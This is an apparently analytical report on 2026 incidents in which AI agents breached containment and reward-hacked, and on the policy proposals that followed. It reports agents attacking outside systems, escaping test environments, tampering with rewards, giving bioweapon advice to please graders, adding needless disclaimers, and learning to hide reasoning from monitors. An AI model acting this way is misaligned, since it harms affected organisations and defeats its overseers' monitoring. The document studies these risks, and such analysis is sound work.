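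On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the pretraining of the company's next model. Business Standard reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. He insisted that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

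The earlier pauses followed specific failures and mostly affected reinforcement learning. This time Anthropic held up pretraining as a precaution, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is also a small exception to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which was that Anthropic would not slow its most advanced work on its own. But the company said when it expected to start again, so this counts as a pause under the definition used here.

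Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a first small step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals for limits the same day. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover only about 15% of the time, and the announcement does not bar Anthropic from using the previous model for that research in the meantime.

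### Applying the six tests

The companies appear to have responded with a series of fixes and pauses. They kept the transformer, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and still judged their models by much the same measures of ability. OpenAI did change part of its scoring. More of its graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and they reward the model for recognising that a task is broken or for stopping safely. This is a real change to its reinforcement learning, but the model still learns by earning rewards.

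Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff and computing power towards security and monitoring, but neither showed any sign of preparing to build its main models in another way. Both also gave up little. Anthropic lost three days of training and some months of engineers' time. OpenAI gave up one research model and the release of one product, and it could train similar models.

The tests of the fault itself are less reassuring. Each time OpenAI repaired the weakness it had just found, the fault came back in a different form. In July, OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, and they went far beyond the intended targets. The September agent was looking up a person, and the October agents were doing ordinary programming. However, the September incident did much less damage than the July one.

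OpenAI and Anthropic both had the problem, though they wrote their code separately and used different training tasks. ETV Bharat also lists Google among the affected firms. The UK institute's report doesn't add evidence about a third developer, because the model involved was Claude, which Anthropic makes. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic also can't show whether rewarding results caused the problem, because both companies also ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards and produced training tasks in a hurry.

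Whether the fault grows with capability is still uncertain. OpenAI says that reward hacks have become more complex as models have improved. In the July test, agents that put more reasoning effort into a task sometimes turned to riskier strategies. But these agents also had harder tasks and better tools than earlier models, and neither company has published a like-for-like comparison that settles the question.

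### Were the tasks at fault, or the rewards?

On one reading, the developers contained their models badly and gave them badly built tasks, and have now fixed both problems. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks support this, since agents with a solvable problem had little reason to ask each other for help. So does a test OpenAI devised after the breach, in which models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In a separate post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI reported replaying a small set of internal jobs on which a model had misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be minor.

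On the other reading, rewarding a model for results teaches it to get them by whatever means work, so the behaviour will return however carefully developers build the tasks. The September incident is good evidence for this. OpenAI could explain the July incident partly by the test, since a hacking exercise rewards an agent for looking for weaknesses, but that does not explain the September incident, in which the agent was trying to identify a writer. ynet reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own incidents, most of which began when a model met an obstacle and looked for a way round it instead of stopping. In one, a university's online tool returned an error, and Claude exploited a flaw in the website to finish the calculation.

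In the most informative experiment, Anthropic further trained a large model on 80 of the company's own environments, in all of which models had cheated during real training or could have cheated. It then tested the model in simulations of the summer's incidents, with another language model playing the outside world. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several already released Claude models behaved nearly as badly.

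Anthropic takes this as evidence that its work on cleaning up environments prevented something worse. That is reasonable, but the result also supports the second reading, because it shows how readily a model rewarded for cheating on ordinary tasks will do dangerous things elsewhere. Anthropic's post compares the model with an earlier version, not with a copy that had the same amount of extra training on 80 sound environments, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the environments' faults and how much from additional reinforcement learning of any kind.

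The two readings differ mainly on whether developers can find faulty rewards faster than they create them. Anthropic says it could not do this in spring 2026. It has since improved its checks, and it also found that training aimed directly at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. But this training uses rewards too, and the model that learned to add excessive disclaimers was exploiting a reward for honesty. A model rewarded for stopping safely might likewise learn to stop whenever a grader seems to be looking for it. Monitoring has the same weakness if developers use it in training, since a model penalised when caught may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to prevent this.

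Neither company claims to have solved the problem. Anthropic wrote that cheating in training was not the only cause of its incidents and that future incidents might have different causes. OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, which is why it depends heavily on isolation.

### What each reading predicts for 2027

| Evidence in 2027 | If containment and faulty tasks were to blame | If rewarding results produces the behaviour |
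|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get out of the offline world, per comparable run | They become rarer with each new model | They stay as common or increase in more capable models |
| Tasks that outsiders have checked and know to be solvable | Models almost never cheat | Models still cheat when it is easier than doing the work |
| Impossible tasks of an unfamiliar kind | Models stop and report the problem | Models stop on the kinds they trained on and look for a way round the others |
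| Live internet access in training | Developers restore it in stages | Developers keep the ban, or restore access and withdraw it again |
| Training runs | Developers seldom have to discard work | Developers discard more runs and hold back more models |

A year without another breach would be weak evidence that the agents had changed, because the offline world may be containing agents that still try to escape. Outsiders would need to know how often agents tried, and only the developers can currently count that.

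The number of incidents could also rise even as agents became safer. Suppose a developer's agents did something unauthorised in 1 of every 100,000 runs in 2026. If the developer made 10 million runs that year, it would have had 100 incidents. If repairs then cut the rate to 1 in 500,000 but the developer made 100 million runs in 2027, it would have 200. These figures are invented, but developers are using agents for more and longer jobs.

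The behaviour is more likely than not to return in some form in 2027. It has already persisted after several fixes, and the September and October incidents involved tasks too ordinary for developers to avoid. The first reading still explains much, especially why the July breach grew so large. Better isolation and faster responses could well keep later incidents small.

Even if the evidence clearly supported the second reading, developers might not abandon the approach. They could accept reward hacking as a permanent problem in building agents, as chipmakers did with Spectre, and manage it with monitoring, discarded runs and occasional pauses. Anthropic's delayed model will not settle the question in January, because pretraining only teaches it to predict text. The relevant evidence will start to arrive when the company begins rewarding the model for results.

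## What would make leading developers reverse together

If AI developers can tolerate reward hacking, as chipmakers have tolerated Spectre, something else would have to make them abandon their current approach together. The industries that gave up CFCs and SHA-1 had evidence that rival firms all accepted, a shared measure of the danger, a substitute, a rule that bound nearly everyone, and a way to check compliance. They also had firms that could afford to move early. AI developers only partly meet these conditions. In autumn 2026, some of their leaders proposed ways to meet more of them, but the proposals would slow or cap the current approach without replacing it.

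### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of progress. The United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

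Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines an American law with five principles. The Turkish broadcaster NTV summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
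- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, somewhat as bank supervisors do.
- After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable.
- Authorities could halt the training or use of an extremely capable model that did not meet safety standards.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. If a developer trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep it out entirely. The developer could still use the previous model, so its research would run about one generation behind but would still be on the same kind of system.

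OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS noted that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

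The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in effect but voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Axios' Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no common auditor or testing method.

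The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will keep its models out of systems they should not access. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

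In Congress, Ro Khanna planned a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | The use of new models to build better ones, and models that fail safety standards | Government authorities |
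| Pachocki's common limits | Base models that score below an agreed log-perplexity | The developers, by mutual commitment |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | How far AI surpasses people | Shared standards, still to be written |
| White House Accord | No level of capability; it asks for controls and audits | Each company's auditor and board |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving AI, until safeguards exist | Federal law |
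| Casar and Sanders's bill | Superintelligent AI, permanently | Federal law |

A company could comply with the first four while still pretraining transformers on text and rewarding them for results. Even the two bills are about what a system can do, so developers could still sell less capable language models. OpenAI, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, says that shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find that out.

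### Evidence that rivals accept

DuPont could not easily dispute the ozone panel's measurements, and AI developers have some evidence that is similarly hard to dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and both say their safety methods need to catch up.

Amodei and OpenAI agree about the pace of development, but neither has said that the approach of rewarding a model for results is a mistake. Amodei still thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, and OpenAI wants better monitoring before it goes much further. Google seems less worried about pace. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan reposting site.

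Embedded evaluators could eventually do the job of the ozone panel, since they would see unpublished results from several companies. An evaluator who reported the same recurring fault in three developers' models would be much harder to dismiss than any outside critic. But according to thezvi, the companies have not yet given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

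### A measure that works across companies

Pachocki wants log-perplexity to be the shared measure because all developers can calculate it for their base models. The usual score is an average per token, however, so it depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two developers test their models on the same page of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the page | 250 | 320 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
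| Total error on the page | 200 | 208 |
| Error per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model B is the worse predictor, despite its lower score per token. Model A gives the actual page a probability about 3,000 times higher (e⁸). If the industry set a limit of 0.70 per token, Model B's developer would have to stop, while Model A's developer could continue.

According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple limit per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. The last row of the table shows that they are right about the adjustment. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company seeking a fair rule in good faith should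 not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to score badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, thought a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim considered perplexity harder to game than most measures, but agreed that sabotaging the score on a known set of text would be simple. An outside tester could make this harder by keeping the text secret and changing it often.

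*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity also conflates accuracy with confidence. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two possible next tokens. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 60%, so its average error is 0.59. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice 99%, so its few mistakes raise its average error to 0.70. Because its error is higher, the more accurate model would look safer under the limit.

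The largest gap in a limit on log-perplexity is still reinforcement learning, which the metric leaves out. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would probably have permitted most of the reasoning models that followed, because OpenAI built them on base models hardly better than GPT-4. It also would not have restricted reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learned to cheat.

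Log-perplexity is therefore a candidate for a shared measure, but it still lacks an agreed danger level of the kind cryptographers had for SHA-1.

### The design that rivals want to protect

Researchers at competing companies have already publicly favoured one design for safety reasons, and it is the design they use now. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety". They argued that developers should try to keep models' written reasoning readable, because people and monitoring programs can search it for signs of bad intentions.

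The argument depends partly on the fact that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in a row. To go further, it has to write something down and read it back, so on a hard enough task some of its reasoning must appear in the chain of thought, where others can see it. On easier tasks the model may not need to write anything revealing, so a monitor can miss some of its reasoning.

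The paper described several ways developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. A model rewarded only for results may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. A developer that penalises suspicious thoughts may teach the model to hide them. A new architecture could also reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, leaving no text to read. The paper asked developers to measure how well they can monitor each model and to consider the result when they train it, release it or choose an architecture.

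These researchers' paper is a reason to expect that safety concerns will sometimes keep developers with the current approach, because a more efficient successor that reasoned without writing out its steps might be harder to supervise than the models it replaced. However, the researchers did not speak officially for their employers or promise to reject any particular design.

The advantage has proved fragile, as the title suggested. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to reduce monitorability much. But in 2026 Anthropic found that some of its training had accidentally rewarded or penalised chains of thought. By November Pachocki expected today's main methods of checking models to degrade further, and models to become better at noticing when someone is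 testing or training them. He wants a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but Free Press Journal reports that he doubts AI-assisted safety work will keep pace with the fastest pretraining progress he thinks possible.

OpenAI's proposed limits might lead to an unplanned reversal. If developers agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until they had a new way to monitor their models, and nobody invented one, the pause would have no end. Researchers might then look seriously for another kind of system. Stein-Perlman thinks the pause would probably be indefinite, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. But developers could keep selling and refining models with a log-perplexity above 0.70, so they might stay paused for years without replacing their current kind of system.

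### A substitute and a first mover

The biggest difference from SHA-1 is that AI developers have no substitute to switch to. Scientist AI, the one candidate designed to avoid building agents, is still a research plan.

The first developer to abandon the current approach would have to be able to survive if that turned out to be a mistake. Google and Meta could afford to experiment because they have large businesses outside AI, but Google is releasing models quickly and has shown no sign of changing its approach. Anthropic is more willing to slow down but depends much more on its models. It can evidently withstand a delay of some months. Amodei said in October that holding back its Mythos model from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a blog by a critic of Anthropic.

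Anthropic's shares rose by several per cent on the day it announced it had postponed pretraining its next model until January. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much the announcement contributed. Investors may also have been relieved that the company was only delaying its next model. The rise is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if the company gave up language models.

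OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This fits the version of the switching game in which a firm gains by keeping its current approach while its rival abandons it. OpenAI's proposed remedy is shared standards, which raises legal questions.

### Antitrust law

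American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a worthy purpose is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to discuss prices until a customer chose an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

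A private agreement among five developers to stop training a type of model could face the same antitrust objection, but there are lawful alternatives. Rivals may lobby together for a law and then obey it. Each company may also stop on its own, even for the same reasons as the others, provided they have not agreed to do so. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve certain voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

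Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is reasonable for audits and shared tests, which leave companies free to compete, but a joint promise to hold back better products is legally riskier. Antitrust law therefore does not rule out a joint reversal, but it makes one more likely to come through the government than through a private deal.

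### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, raised a similar objection to Amodei's second essay. He said rules for companies with armies of lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had not explained how to keep the regulator trustworthy. From the other side of politics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race whose pace he wanted to help set.

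DuPont also stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer, so a selfish motive does not make a rule bad. A better test is whom each part of the proposal would burden. Audits and risk reports cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they favour the incumbents unless the law exempts smaller firms. The waiting period would instead burden the leader if the law copied Anthropic's own rule, which covers only models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up.

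Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying a federal AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted lenient rules would be unlikely to ask for either. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore fairly weak against the waiting period, but stronger against any testing rules that the largest developers help write.

### China and open models

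A rule that covered only American developers might help their Chinese competitors. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-week pause would use up about 12–23% of such a lead. That loss is tolerable, but abandoning the approach for two years would use up more than the whole lead. Chinese competition is therefore a much stronger objection to a reversal than to the measures Amodei proposes.

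He set out several possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would commit governments to testing models before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. None of these would require anyone to give up language models. That would be a larger sacrifice for both governments, and neither has proposed it.

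Open-weight models raise a further problem because anyone can download their parameters, and no rule can recall the copies. But having a copy isn't enough to train a more capable successor. Training at the frontier also takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which governments can control more easily than files. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed outside it. Restricting access to chips could serve the same purpose for an AI agreement, though China has strong reasons to make its own chips.

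### Checking that everyone has stopped

No outsider can confirm that Anthropic delayed its training run because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. This makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there could be expensive, but the prospectus is still Anthropic's own account.

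Outsiders can inspect a website's certificate, but they can't see the training method an AI developer uses inside its data centres. Power use can show that the chips are busy, but not what they are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a more precise check in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that it produced the saved copies.

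This could in principle reveal a forbidden architecture or training method, but it would require changes to chips, an inventory of where they are, and inspectors whom rival companies and governments trust. The Accord requires none of these. Each company chooses its own auditor, so five favourable reports in January could be based on five different standards.

### Pressure from the courts

A court could bind a developer without its agreement. California and several nonprofits sued in November 2026, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported a suit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. A nationwide order against all five would be binding and would cover nearly all the leading developers.

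Such an order is unlikely to come soon. In federal court, a private plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. To win an early injunction, they must also show that they will probably succeed, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. These things are hard to prove about a catastrophe that has not occurred. The break-ins of 2026 were real injuries, but a judge could order better security without stopping development. Suing is easier for a state in some respects, because it can enforce its own laws on behalf of its residents.

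The tobacco litigation of the 1990s suggests that developers are more likely to change some of their practices together than to abandon their approach. In November 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states. They continued to sell cigarettes, but they accepted limits on advertising, closed some of their joint research and lobbying bodies, and agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years.

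Those lawsuits also revealed internal documents showing what the companies had known. Similar documents from AI developers could matter more to a joint reversal than the judgment. If they showed that researchers at several companies had independently concluded that the training method was at fault, executives would find it much harder to keep blaming individual mistakes.

New laws may come faster than court orders. Actualno says Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and several of them want restrictions. But Trump opposes strong regulation and can veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

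### Signs that a reversal had begun

Some possible events in early 2027 would be easy to mistake for a reversal, but are compatible with keeping the current approach. Anthropic may extend its delay, which Amodei has said it will do if the safety work is unfinished in January. The companies may announce that they have met the Accord's deadlines, or agree on a first number for a common limit. The following signs would be better evidence that developers were abandoning the current approach.

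| By this date | Sign of a reversal | What a pause would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Anthropic cancels its delayed pretraining run and says it will not train another model that way | It starts the run, or says what has to improve before it can |
| 30 June 2027 | At least two leading developers name a training method they will give up for good, and a date for stopping | They publish a limit on capability, a longer waiting period or stricter audits |
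| 31 December 2027 | A listed developer tells investors that it has cancelled major computing contracts because its new approach does not need them | It keeps the contracts and uses the chips for safety work or existing customers |
| 31 December 2027 | Congress or a court forbids a way of training models, whatever the models can do | It forbids systems above a certain capability until safeguards exist |
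| 30 June 2028 | At least two leading developers have advertised no jobs in training language models for six months, while hiring for another approach | They move some staff to security and keep recruiting for both |
| 31 December 2028 | Three leading developers have flagship products built on another approach and have stopped training successors to their language models | They sell the new system alongside new versions of the old one |

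The cancelled contracts would be strong evidence because cancelling them costs so much, but a developer could leave the approach without cancelling any, since most alternatives run on the same chips. The job advertisements are easier to check but also easier to misread, because a company may recruit privately or let AI do more of the work. A ban on a training method would be the weakest evidence of what developers believed, because they might obey it while appealing and return to the old method if they won.
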